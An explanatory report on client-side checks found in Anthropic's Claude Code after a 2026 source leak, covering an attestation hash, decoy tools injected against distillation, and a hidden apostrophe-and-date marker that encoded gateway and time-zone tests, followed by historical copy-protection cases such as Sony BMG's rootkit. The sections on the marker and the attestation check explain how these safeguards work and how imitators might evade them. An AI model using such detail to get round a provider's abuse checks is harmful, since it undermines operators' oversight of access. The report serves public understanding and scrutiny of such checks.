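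Claude Code normally reaches users in minified form, with comments removed and names shortened, which makes the code hard to read. The readable source code leaked on 31 March 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. Chaofan Shou noticed it, and copies spread within hours. Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging the release caused the leak, and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed.

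Reading the source that morning, alex000kim found a client attestation check. It works in four steps:

1. The part of the client written in JavaScript prepares the request. In the attribution block it leaves a placeholder, a field named "cch" followed by five zeros.
2. It hands the request to Bun, the program that runs the JavaScript. Bun's networking code is compiled, so it consists of machine instructions that are much harder to read.
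3. Just before the request leaves the computer, the compiled code finds the five zeros and writes a hash over them. The hash has the same length as the placeholder, so the stated length of the request is still correct.
4. Anthropic's server can check the hash to see whether the request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code.

Readers of the leaked files could see where the hash went but not how the client computed it, because Anthropic keeps that calculation in a private version of Bun. The client's JavaScript never handles the finished hash.

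Five characters is very short for a hash, but it is probably enough here. If the characters are hexadecimal digits, as is usual, there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible values. That is far fewer than for SHA-256, but a random guess still has only about one chance in a million of being right, and Anthropic's server can detect an account that keeps guessing wrong.

The code that computes the hash runs on the customer's own computer, without a protected key, so the hash is no stronger as evidence than any secret in ordinary software. alex000kim's claim that the program "cryptographically proves" that it is the real client is therefore too strong. The hash does make imitation harder for a tool like OpenCode, whose makers must copy a calculation they cannot easily read and update their copy when Anthropic changes it.

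alex000kim also calls the check "basically DRM for API calls". DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that lets a seller control how customers use what they have bought. The comparison is apt in one respect, since the check can restrict which program a paying subscriber uses to reach a service they have paid for. But DRM usually locks something that is already in the customer's hands, and here the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

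It is harder to establish whether the check was in force. The source includes a build-time setting that determines whether the program contains the check, and a switch that Anthropic can use remotely. A code comment says that the server "tolerates unknown extra fields", from which alex000kim infers that the server may have been fairly lenient. It might have rejected a request with the wrong hash, or only logged it. Anthropic later acknowledged in its compatibility guide that the server rejected some auto mode requests that arrived without an attribution block, but this does not establish how the server handled a wrong hash.

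The source code also contained measures against distillation. When one is on, the client requests that the server add decoy tools to the model's instructions, so anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model collects descriptions of tools that don't exist. Another replaces the assistant's text between tool calls with summaries, but only for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic controls the settings that turn both measures on, so the source code doesn't show how many customers received decoys.

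Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News paid more attention to a different feature, the client's search of each prompt for swear words and complaints, apparently to detect frustrated users. This is a check on use, the most intrusive kind in the first section's ranking, but alex000kim reports that the general reaction was amusement that an AI company relied on simple word matching. The attestation check reveals far less about a person, and it mattered most to people who wanted to use another harness.

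### The hidden marker

Version 2.1.91 of Claude Code came out on 2 April, two days after the leak, and contained a function that was not in the leaked source. No one described the function publicly for nearly three months.

According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported it first. The fullest account of the code came on 30 June from the web developer Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In this case the hiding place was a line that tells the model the date:

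Today's date is 2026-06-30.

The client could change the apostrophe in "Today's" and the hyphens in the date. It first looked at the base URL. If the user had not set one, or had set it to Anthropic's own address, the function stopped and the line stayed as it was. For any other address it ran three tests:

- **Time zone.** Does the computer use the time zone "Asia/Shanghai" or "Asia/Urumqi"?
- **Domain list.** Does the server address belong to a domain on a built-in list? Schmalbach, who reproduced the finding the same day, counted 147 entries. They include large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, AI laboratories, and services that look like resellers or routers for Claude.
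- **Laboratory names.** Does the address contain any of eleven words, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu"? Most are the names of Chinese AI companies or their services, and one, "xaminim", is "minimax" backwards.

The two tests on the address determined which of four apostrophes the client used, and the time zone determined whether the date had hyphens or slashes. The line therefore had eight possible versions and could carry three bits, one for the result of each test.

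The three digits in the table are the answers for domain list, laboratory name and time zone, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The codes beginning with U+ identify characters in Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use.

| Domain on the list? | Laboratory name? | Apostrophe | Hyphens (other time zones) | Slashes (the two Chinese time zones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' (U+0027, the usual one) | 000 | 001 |
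| Yes | No | ’ (U+2019) | 100 | 101 |
| No | Yes | ʼ (U+02BC) | 010 | 011 |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ (U+02B9) | 110 | 111 |

Suppose a bank in Paris sends all its Claude Code traffic through its own gateway, at gateway.example.fr. The address is not Anthropic's, so the client runs the tests. The domain is not on the list, the address contains none of the eleven words, and the laptop uses Paris time. The result is 000, and the line is the same as on a direct connection, so Anthropic could not tell from it that the bank used a gateway.

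Now suppose a laptop in Shanghai sends its requests to api.moonshot.ai. The domain moonshot.ai is on the list, the address contains "moonshot", and the time zone is "Asia/Shanghai". All three answers are yes, so the result is 111 and the client writes:

Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.

Schmalbach got the same line by running the function on its own with the address deepseek.cn and the Shanghai time zone. With api.deepseek.com and Berlin time, the function returned 010, which means that only the laboratory name matched, so DeepSeek's main domain was evidently not on the list.

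The tests were crude. If the Paris banker came back from a trip to Shanghai with a laptop still set to Shanghai time, the line would change to 001. The first entry on the list is "cn", and the code accepts any address that ends in a listed domain, so it matches every address under China's national domain, no matter who runs the server or where the user is. The name test accepts a match anywhere in the address. A firm that named its first AI server gateway01ai.example.com would trigger it by accident, because "01ai" is one of the eleven words.

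Some press reports were only partly right to describe the marker as a tracker for users in China, because a programmer in Beijing who connected directly to Anthropic would not have triggered it. On a direct connection, Anthropic sees the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and usually indicates the country. When the user connects through a gateway, Anthropic sees the gateway's address instead, and the marker restored a little of the information this hides.

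Schmalbach also corrected the claim that the client was detecting VPNs, services that route traffic through another computer to hide its origin. The function used only the base URL and the time zone. It did not look up an IP address, examine network connections or check which programs were running.

The evidence that this code existed is very strong. Thereallo's copy had Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June, which makes it very unlikely that someone else had added the function. Schmalbach examined the packages that Anthropic publishes and described the same tests, words and apostrophes. Anthropic then confirmed that the code existed.

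### Why the signal sat in the prompt

Anthropic has told the public what the marker was for, but outsiders can only infer why the client hid it in the model's instructions when it already had ordinary telemetry. The client's design suggests two reasons.

One is that a gateway can block telemetry more easily than the date line. Claude Code sends telemetry to a separate address on Anthropic's servers, and minzique found a setting that turns it off together with other non-essential traffic. Anthropic could expect a reseller to use that setting. A gateway cannot so easily withhold the instructions, because the model needs them, and if it forwards them whole, it forwards the date line too. Schmalbach points out that delivery still depends on the gateway, which can also read the marker.

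The other likely reason is concealment. A field labelled "gateway check" would have revealed to resellers what Anthropic was looking for. The code also obscured its two lists. It combined each character with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated, and then converted the result to base64, a standard text encoding. The XOR step turns "cn" into "85", for example. The key is in the same program, so the lists are easy to decode, but a simple text search would not find the names. According to The Decoder, the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check.

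Habit might explain why the marker was in the instructions. minzique found that the attribution block is also sent as text at the start of the instructions, although it is labelled a header, so the team may have reused a route it already had. But habit does not explain why the marker was disguised, since anyone who reads the attribution block can see that it is there and what its fields are called.

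Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a fraud check loses much of its value once fraudsters know exactly how it works. Thereallo wanted a documented telemetry field, a visible policy and an entry in the release notes, which would have been honest but would have caught few resellers. Schmalbach suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would announce that prompts may contain routing information but keep the details secret. This would have done Anthropic little harm, because resellers already have reason to suspect that it is looking for them, and ordinary customers would at least have known that the check existed.

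The functions that Thereallo printed do not check the telemetry setting, so a user who had turned telemetry off and used a listed gateway would still have sent the marker. Anthropic's documentation describes that setting as a way to stop usage reports. Strictly, the marker was a configuration report and not telemetry in Anthropic's sense, but few users would make that distinction. Thereallo concluded that the hidden signal made every other privacy claim harder to believe.

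### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would remove it fully in the next day's release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July.

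The marker's purpose fits Anthropic's earlier statements. Its eleven words include the names of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic had accused in February of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (Bork, 2026) describes a larger accusation, which Anthropic made in June in a letter to leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that people associated with Alibaba and its Qwen model had conducted 28.8 million interactions through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba has not commented.

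The June figures average about 1,150 interactions per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If the traffic was spread evenly, a limit on each account's use would not have caught it, and Anthropic would have had good reason to look for something that connected the accounts, such as a shared gateway.

The figures are Anthropic's own, and only Anthropic holds the records behind them. Outside research gives some support to the general claim that Chinese laboratories distil American models. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed ways to detect distillation and found substantial evidence of it in most of the Chinese models they examined. One Qwen model repeatedly seemed to mimic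 Claude and, in some intensive tests, identified itself as Claude. These findings support Anthropic's account of the problem, but they are not evidence that the marker helped.

According to the dates in the June letter, the marker was in the client throughout the alleged Alibaba campaign. It may have helped Anthropic discover the accounts, it may have missed them, or the accounts may never have used Claude Code. Anthropic could determine which from its records.

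Shihipar's "March" also conflicts with the published versions. Schmalbach found a plain date line in version 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April. Anthropic may have tested the marker internally in March, or finished the code then and released it a few days later, or Shihipar may have been giving an approximate date. The difference is small, but it affects how long customers ran the check without knowing, which was 89 days if counted from the 2 April release to Thereallo's post.

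"Experiment" is an odd word for code that Anthropic put in the ordinary release, since customers had no way to know they were taking part. Removing the code did not mean such checks had ended, because Shihipar mentioned stronger measures without describing them. If those measures run on Anthropic's servers, outsiders will not find them by reading the client's code.

While the marker was in use, the US government gave Anthropic another reason to know who its users were. On 12 June, according to Bork, the Commerce Department restricted foreign users' access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline worldwide. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, the day of Thereallo's post. A time zone and a server address would have helped little with such a rule, because neither shows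 a person's nationality. A company under rules like this may want much stronger proof of identity than the marker could provide.

### The reaction

The people who found the marker were more restrained than many who wrote about it. Thereallo said it was not malicious but a strange choice for a developer tool that asks for trust. Schmalbach declined to call it proven spyware and preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting". LegitMichel777 was harsher, calling it a fundamental violation of user trust.

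Much of the criticism concerned the access the program already has to users' machines, where it can read files, run commands and change code. The security company Malwarebytes commented that developers who accept this risk expect bugs and perhaps some telemetry, but not a hidden channel. The concern is reasonable even though the marker itself revealed little, because users cannot inspect everything such a program does and depend on its maker to tell them.

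Thereallo and others also argued that a determined adversary could evade the check, so it mainly burdened ordinary developers with unusual setups, such as company gateways and research tools. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company gateway that was not on the list left the line unchanged unless the laptop was set to Chinese time. The code also only added a mark, and any penalty would have come from Anthropic's servers. Still, people who triggered the marker innocently had no way to find out or object.

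Belanger noted that the news was especially awkward for Anthropic because the company had refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil people in the United States and was suing the administration over the consequences.

The largest known customer reaction came from Alibaba, which told employees in early July that it would ban Claude Code at work from 10 July. In the memo, which the South China Morning Post had seen and Belanger quotes from, Alibaba cited "back-door risks" as its reason for adding the program to its list of high-risk software. Bork, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that the ban covers all Anthropic products and that staff must switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant.

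Alibaba had other reasons for its ban. Anthropic had accused it of distillation a few weeks earlier, and had barred companies under majority Chinese control from using its products since September 2025. A source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking those terms. Alibaba's ban also moves its programmers to an Alibaba product. The marker may have prompted the ban, but the ban is poor evidence of how a customer without these other reasons would have reacted.

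On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, a security platform under the industry ministry, warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code contained a "security backdoor". According to Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026), the agency claimed that a monitoring mechanism could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent. It told organisations to check their systems at once and to remove the affected versions or install a newer one. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that the agency also called for tighter control of the connections that development tools make from within important business networks.

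The range of versions matches what the developers found, but the marker was not a backdoor in the usual computer security sense of a hidden way into a system. It sent three bits outward, attached to a request that the user had chosen to send, and gave nobody access to anything. Claude Code has had separate security flaws that could let attackers run code or write files, and the security vendor Penligent warns against confusing those with the marker.

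The claim about location is fair if a time zone counts as a rough location. The claim about identity is harder to match to the marker, since three yes-or-no answers cannot identify anyone. However, in the code that Thereallo printed, the same part of the instructions also contains the user's email address in plain text when the client has it, and the agency may have had that in mind.

The warning was also unusual consumer advice, because neither side officially allows the product in China. Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the Chinese government has not approved Anthropic's services for public use and that Anthropic restricts access from China. Many researchers and engineers there use Claude anyway through foreign proxies, and employers often help pay for it.

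In reply, Anthropic told AFP, as published by TAG24 in *Chinese regulator warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic's popular Claude AI*, that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity. It called this a standard way to detect fraud and abuse. It also said that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. Two days after the warning, McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, reported the same position from the company, that the mechanism was an anti-abuse experiment and not a backdoor.

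The AFP statement matches the code on what the client checked. But the complaint was mostly about the disguise, and calling the inputs standard doesn't address that. The reply about China doesn't either, since the client ran the tests for everyone who used a gateway, including customers in Paris or Chicago who were entitled to use the product.

Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, told the South China Morning Post that the mechanism was a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company, and expected more of them to follow Alibaba. Bork also quotes Ben Hu of the Hong Kong China Network Security Association, who thinks Chinese companies will have to judge AI providers partly by how much politics can affect their reliability. Both commentators treat the marker as a sign of Anthropic's attitude toward China as much as a technical fault. A marker carrying three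 bits of data was unlikely to cause the same dispute if the companies had trusted each other.

### What the client's code cannot show

Anything done with the marker after it left the client happened on Anthropic's servers. Thereallo thought that Anthropic "probably" read the marker there, and Schmalbach, who had not recorded live traffic, would not claim that every gateway passed it on. Shihipar's explanation that the marker was an experiment makes it very likely that Anthropic did read it, since an experiment needs results. He did not say whether the server logged the marker, combined it with other signals, or limited or closed accounts because of it.

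The code also does not show how long Anthropic kept the results. A marker that the server read and discarded within seconds would be a small intrusion, but one kept in a customer's record for years could affect later decisions about the account, perhaps after the customer had changed employer or moved country. Penligent notes that Anthropic had not published an advisory with a complete list of the affected versions, so the reported range is based on outsiders' tests and the Chinese warning.

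The number of people affected is unknown too. It depends on how many customers used a custom base URL, how many of those matched a test, and how many gateways passed the line on unchanged. Only Anthropic could count the markers that arrived, and its count would leave out any that gateways had removed.

This uncertainty leaves room for rumour. Fakti.bg, the Bulgarian news site that published *Скрит механизъм в Claude Code засече VPN и местоположение*, examined a claim that Anthropic was automatically blocking everyone who used Claude from Russia, where it does not offer the service. Some Russian users had lost access after using a VPN and received notices about "suspicious signals". The site concluded that these cases proved Anthropic closes some accounts, but not that it had a rule against all Russian users. The marker probably did not cause these users to lose access. It checked only for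 Chinese time zones and a mostly Chinese list of addresses, so a laptop on Moscow time with an unlisted gateway would have produced the ordinary date line.

Anthropic can also change how the client behaves without releasing a new version. In version 2.1.81, minzique counted 784 remote flags, which are named settings that the client fetches from a server. Most only name telemetry events, but some turn features on or off. Two customers with identical copies of the program may therefore see it behave differently, and reading the code may not show which behaviour a particular customer got.

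Recording the client's traffic helps with some of these questions but would easily have missed the marker. Researchers often record traffic by setting the base URL to a proxy on their own computer. That address was not on the list, so a researcher in Berlin would have recorded an ordinary date. To find the marker in traffic, researchers would have needed to try a listed address or a Chinese time zone, which they had no reason to do before someone had read the code.

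Anyone who inspects the client's code can therefore confirm that a check exists and detect a false account of what it collects. Outsiders can learn what a company does with the result only if someone independent examines its servers and records, or if the company publishes figures that others can test.

### Rival coding tools

Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which compete with Claude Code, are open source, so people can read their published code without first undoing minification, as they must with Claude Code. alex000kim thinks this comparison is too favorable to them, because the two companies published a toolkit for building agents, not the complete workings of a flagship product.

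An open client would make a marker like Anthropic's harder to hide, because readers could see the lists in the published code and when a developer added them. Fakti.bg found no public confirmation that ChatGPT, Gemini or other rivals use the same mechanism, though it thought they might well have fraud checks. Those checks could run entirely on the companies' servers, where publishing the client's code would not reveal them.

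## Copy protection: case histories

Record labels and software companies put checks on their customers' computers long before AI developers did. Some of those checks failed publicly, and the resulting lawsuits and apologies left a detailed record. The best documented case is the music CDs sold in 2005 by Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company.

### Sony BMG's music CDs

Sony BMG used two copy protection programs on its CDs, XCP from the British company First 4 Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm of Arizona. The discs played normally on a stereo, but on a Windows computer they installed software that typically let the customer burn three copies and kept the songs from going directly onto an iPod. The fullest technical account is *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten analyzed both programs.

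Both relied on autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program from a disc as soon as someone inserts it. XCP began by showing a licence agreement. While the customer read it, the installer compared the names of all running programs with a list of nearly 200 copying tools. If it found one, it gave the customer 30 seconds to close the tool before ejecting the disc. It also ejected the disc if the customer declined the licence.

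MediaMax installed files before it showed the licence and left them on the computer even if the customer declined. For version 5.0 the total was 13 files and 15.8 megabytes, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance*, an agreement Sony BMG signed with 39 states and the District of Columbia around the end of 2006. Someone who declined once and later inserted another MediaMax disc could end up with the protection permanently switched on. Halderman and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm intended that or had never tested for it, but they had no doubt that the company chose to install software without consent.

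Once active, both programs examined every disc put in the drive. If software other than the approved player tried to read a protected disc, XCP replaced the music with random noise, and MediaMax made the music sound as if the disc were badly scratched.

**Concealment.** Customers could have deleted this software if they had been able to see it, so XCP included a rootkit, which is software that hides other software from the computer's owner. A program that wants to list the files on a computer asks the kernel, the core of the operating system. XCP altered the kernel so that such requests went through its own code first. That code removed every file, running program and setting whose name began with "$sys$" from the answer. XCP's own components had names of this kind, and they alone received the full answer. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2007), XCP also appeared in one Windows list as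 "Plug and Play Device Manager". (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.)

XCP's rootkit hid anything whose name began with "$sys$", no matter who had written it. A virus that lacked the privileges to install its own rootkit could hide by using that prefix, and at least two malicious programs did so. MediaMax 5.0 let any user of a computer alter its program files, so someone with a restricted account could plant code there that would run with much greater privileges when an administrator next played a MediaMax disc.

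The discs with XCP, and some with MediaMax 5.0, came with a player that contacted a server each time the customer inserted the disc. The player requested a picture or advertisement to display and sent a code for the album. The server could record that code with the date, the time and the computer's IP address. Halderman and Felten write that the suppliers had denied collecting such information.

Accounts differ on what Sony BMG did with the data. When the FTC announced its settlement in *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*, it charged that the company had monitored people's listening and sent them targeted marketing. According to the agreement with the states, an outside consultant's "privacy audit" had confirmed that Sony BMG was not using the feature to monitor listeners or collect personal information. The two accounts may describe different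 things, since the company could receive a listener's address and album without building a record of each listener. The agreement summarizes the audit in one sentence, so readers can't judge how thorough it was, but outsiders have no such audit of the hidden marker in Claude Code.

Sony BMG had been selling XCP discs for about six months when Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on one of his own computers while testing a detection program he had helped write. He published his findings on 31 October 2005. Thomas Hesse, Sony BMG's president of global digital business, responded that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is, so why should they care about it?", as quoted in Consumerist's *Article Recounts Sony's Rootkit Debacle In Detail* (2007).

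Customers who wanted to remove XCP had trouble doing so. They had to fill in an online form, wait days for an email, fill in a second form, install some software, and wait for another email with a link. The resulting uninstaller worked only for a limited time and on one computer. The only explanation Halderman and Felten could find for this procedure was that it was meant to discourage people from uninstalling XCP. Customers who deleted the files by hand could lose the use of their CD drive, because Windows kept looking for the deleted components whenever it started the drive.

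Public pressure then led Sony BMG to promise simpler uninstallers, but these created a worse security flaw. Both suppliers built theirs as an ActiveX control, a small program that a web page can operate through the browser. The control accepted a web address, then downloaded and ran the program it found there, without checking that the address belonged to the supplier or that the program was genuine. It also stayed on the computer after the removal, so any other website could give it the address of a malicious program and take over the machine. Halderman and Felten built a harmless demonstration of the attack for XCP. They also found that the first patch for the flaw in MediaMax could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

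**Recall and remedies.** In November 2005 Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and stopped making MediaMax ones. It had safe uninstallers for both programs by 8 December. It had shipped about 5 million XCP discs, of which customers had bought about 3 million. A year after the recall began, about 3 million had still not come back. Since that is about the number sold, it suggests that the recall mostly recovered unsold discs from shops and that most buyers did not return theirs.

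The company then settled a series of legal claims:

- **Class action, May 2006.** Customers who returned an XCP disc received an unprotected replacement, $7.50 and free downloads. Owners of MediaMax discs also received free downloads.
- **California, December 2006.** California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) lists $622,000 in penalties, $128,000 in costs, and refunds of up to $175 for each customer who had paid for repairs. Californians had bought about 930,000 of the discs, so the penalties came to about 67 cents a disc.
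- **FTC, June 2007.** Sony BMG had to pay up to $150 towards the repair of each computer damaged by attempts to remove XCP, and to keep the exchange programme open for longer. It paid no fine and did not admit breaking the law.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) matters mainly for the rules it set for Sony BMG. Before installing copy protection, the company must describe on screen the limits it imposes, and the customer must click a clearly labelled button to agree. The company may not hide files or give them misleading names, and it must supply a working uninstaller. Before a disc sends information about customers, their computers or their use of the disc, the company must tell them and get their consent. The order lasts until at least 28 June 2027.

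One member of the public had asked the FTC to ban such software altogether. The agency refused, in a letter published as FTC's *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), because it thought copy protection had legitimate uses. The FTC objected to Sony BMG installing vulnerable software without adequate notice or consent and then hiding it so that customers could not remove it. By this reasoning, a company may install software that checks its customers' computers if it tells them, gets their consent and lets them remove it.

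The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that the ban on cloaking practically guaranteed that people would get around the protection, because hackers can more easily find and defeat software that a company isn't allowed to hide. The argument is sound in general, and it resembles the case for keeping a fraud check secret. But it is a poor defence of XCP, whose concealment exposed customers to attack and did little to stop copying. People could already defeat XCP by holding down the Shift key as they inserted the disc, or by inking over its outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Sony BMG itself told customers how to make an unprotected copy, because so many wanted the songs on an iPod.

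Halderman and Felten explain the design largely by the different interests of the label and its suppliers. First 4 Internet and SunnComm were small firms with little reputation to lose, and they gained from every computer that had their software on it because a large installed base would attract other labels. Sony BMG had much more to lose but probably knew less about what the software did, which only partly excuses it. *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, by Mulligan and Perzanowski, argues, in Consumerist's summary, that Sony BMG either meant to harm its customers or failed to evaluate its suppliers' software properly before releasing it. An AI developer that writes its own client cannot blame a supplier.

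Halderman and Felten give three reasons why people didn't just grumble and install the update, as they usually do with a security flaw. Nobody expected a music CD to contain software, or needed it to. Much of the harm came from deliberate choices, including the rootkit, the hidden reporting and the missing uninstallers. The suppliers' mistakes were also harder to fix because the software installed itself so aggressively. MediaMax, for example, restored its unsafe file permissions every time someone played a disc. The first reason applies less to an AI coding assistant, because users know they are installing software that connects to a server, but the second applies to any check that a developer disguises.

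### Windows Genuine Advantage

Microsoft's programme against counterfeit copies of Windows XP had two parts. Validation, introduced in July 2005, sent Microsoft information about the computer and determined whether its copy of Windows was licensed. Notifications, which Microsoft began testing that November, displayed reminders on computers that had failed validation.

In June 2006 the privacy advocate Lauren Weinstein confirmed online rumours that computers were contacting Microsoft every day, even after passing validation. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Admits WGA Phones Home*, the company called this contact a "safety switch". Microsoft (2006) explained on 8 June that the computers were checking for a new settings file, which let the company change how often the reminders appeared or switch the program off if the trial went wrong. Microsoft said it received only standard server log information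 from the checks. It called its failure to tell customers about them an "oversight" and promised to reduce them to once every 14 days.

Less than three weeks later Microsoft (2006) removed the contact altogether and issued a clearer licence agreement. Patrizio (2006), in *Microsoft Makes Slight Change to WGA Notification*, reported that the new version still checked every 14 days whether a copy was genuine. In its announcement, Microsoft said only that validation would continue periodically, so the 14-day figure may come from the earlier plan.

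If Microsoft's description was accurate, the daily contact revealed very little, and one sentence disclosing it in the licence agreement might have prevented the dispute. Microsoft made its failure to disclose the contact worse by delivering Notifications, still a test version, through Automatic Updates, the channel customers relied on for security fixes. Microsoft answered that installing it was optional and that people who declined would still get high-priority updates.

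Validation already showed signs of making mistakes. Oates (2006), in *Microsoft product phones home every day*, reported that customers of two British dealers had complained that the program wrongly called their software illegal. Some may have bought counterfeits without knowing it, so the complaints are weak evidence by themselves.

The evidence from the following year is much stronger, because Microsoft admitted the error. On Friday 24 August 2007, its staff accidentally sent unfinished code to the servers that handled activation (the step that unlocks a new copy of Windows) and validation. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that the servers had not yet been upgraded for stronger encryption of product keys, and they began to reject genuine copies. Staff reversed the change in less than half an hour, which fixed activation. They assumed it had fixed validation too, but they had no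 monitoring to show that validation was still failing.

Validation failed from about 3:30 on Friday afternoon until 11:15 the next morning, Pacific time. Microsoft learned of the problem from customer service calls and posts on its forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Validation Issue that Withheld Vista Features*. Customers saw a message that their copy of Windows was not genuine. Those with Windows Vista, the successor to XP, also lost some features, including its graphical display style and some spyware protection. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) puts the number of affected computers at fewer than 12,000, a small number for a product as common as Windows. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate because Microsoft did not say how many validations it handled that night.

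Microsoft had tried to protect customers from this sort of failure by letting every copy pass validation when the company's servers were unreachable. The safeguard didn't help here because the servers were reachable but returned the wrong result. One reader who commented on Microsoft's explanation asked why the company hadn't disconnected the servers while it made repairs. That would have let every copy pass, but somebody at Microsoft first had to know that validation was still failing.

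Another commenter, a software developer in Germany, had believed the message and accused his son and a friend of his daughter's of stealing his licence key. He then spent two hours on the phone and online with people who knew nothing about the fault. His story is unverified, but it illustrates a harm that a count of affected computers leaves out: people who are wrongly accused may believe the accusation or blame someone else. The Gartner analyst Michael Silver, quoted in Slashdot's *WGA Meltdown Blamed On Human Error*, said that a system that isn't totally reliable shouldn't be so punitive.

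### TurboTax

Intuit's TurboTax accounted for 71% of US unit sales of tax preparation software in 2001. For tax year 2002 Intuit added product activation, which tied each copy to one computer. Customers could install the program on a second computer and work on their return there, but could not print it, file it electronically or save it as a PDF, according to eWeek's *TurboTax Test Results Uncover Real Problems*.

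Intuit announced the change in September 2001, according to Internet News' *TurboTax Limit on Single Computers Sparks Outcry*, but many customers first heard of it when they installed the program. Intuit had said less about some of the details. Macrovision's copy protection wrote data to an undocumented part of the hard disk that Windows uses when it starts. eWeek's *Turbo Tax* reports that Intuit's servers also recorded the date and time of each activation. eWeek's testers learned this when they asked why they had been able to activate one early copy on several computers.

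Complaints spread in January 2003. Hellweg (2003), in *Intuit's lesson for MSFT and Hollywood*, compared customer reviews on Amazon. The previous year's edition had eight reviews, averaging four and a half stars out of five, while the edition with activation had 578, averaging one and a half. That jump in the number of reviews is too large to ignore, but the ratings cannot establish what share of buyers were unhappy, because people who write reviews are not typical customers and angry campaigns attract more of them.

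Intuit first supplied an uninstaller for the copy protection. Then, on 14 May 2003, it announced that it would drop activation from paid copies. In October it apologised in advertisements in *USA Today* and *The Wall Street Journal*, according to CRN's *Intuit Apologizes To TurboTax Customers*. It also changed its licence to let customers install the program on more than one computer, according to Techdirt's *Intuit Apologizes For Product Activation* (2003).

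It is less clear that activation cost Intuit money. Hellweg blames the backlash for quarterly revenue of $634.7 million, when Intuit had told analysts to expect at least $685 million. But that revenue was 29% higher than a year earlier. Taschek (2003), in *Activation Aggravation*, concluded from similar figures that activation both annoys customers and brings in money. Hachman (2003), in *Intuit Will Discontinue Product Activation*, adds that paid TurboTax federal returns rose 12%, while returns prepared with any software rose 8%.

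These figures do not settle the matter, because nobody knows what Intuit would have sold without activation. They do fit the explanation that Intuit had expected households with two computers to buy a second copy, and too few did. The company said that activation had not delivered the expected growth in revenue and profit. On that account, Intuit dropped a check that was a financial disappointment and that customers hated, and it might have kept a more profitable one despite the same complaints.

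### Checks that lasted

Intuit kept activation only for the free trial copies it continued to mail out, which customers had to pay to unlock. Its spokesman defended this, saying that a company that ships a free working copy has the right to ask for payment. Trial users received a free copy before the check restricted them, but people who had bought TurboTax in a shop had already paid, and the check only removed a use they had been accustomed to.

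Windows activation has lasted much longer. Customers and commentators protested loudly when Microsoft introduced it with Office XP and Windows XP, according to a column in ExtremeTech. Microsoft included it in Vista anyway and still uses it in Windows. Microsoft also kept validation after the dispute of 2006 and the failure of 2007.

Microsoft's *Misperceptions about WGA*, from the summer of 2006, lists services the company had reserved for customers with genuine copies in return, including Internet Explorer 7, Windows Defender and most of Windows Update. Microsoft also offered free replacements to people who had unknowingly bought a high-quality counterfeit. The replacements were a real benefit, but the other items are less generous than they look, because Windows Update had not required validation before July 2005. Licensed customers now had to pass a check to keep a service they already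 had.

Steam, the online game store that Valve opened in 2003, checks a player's account to confirm that they own a game, and the same account lets them download the game again on a new computer. TurboTax's activation gave no comparable benefit to customers who bought a new laptop.

Some checks lasted partly because of what people received and partly because switching products was hard. TurboTax customers chose a tax program every year and could move to a rival such as TaxCut. A Windows user who objected to activation would have had to replace the operating system and probably many programs as well. Windows activation therefore shows that a company can keep an unpopular check when customers find it hard to leave, but it is much weaker evidence that customers think the check is fair.

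| Check | What it checked | Disclosed beforehand? | Harm to legitimate users | Who discovered the problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
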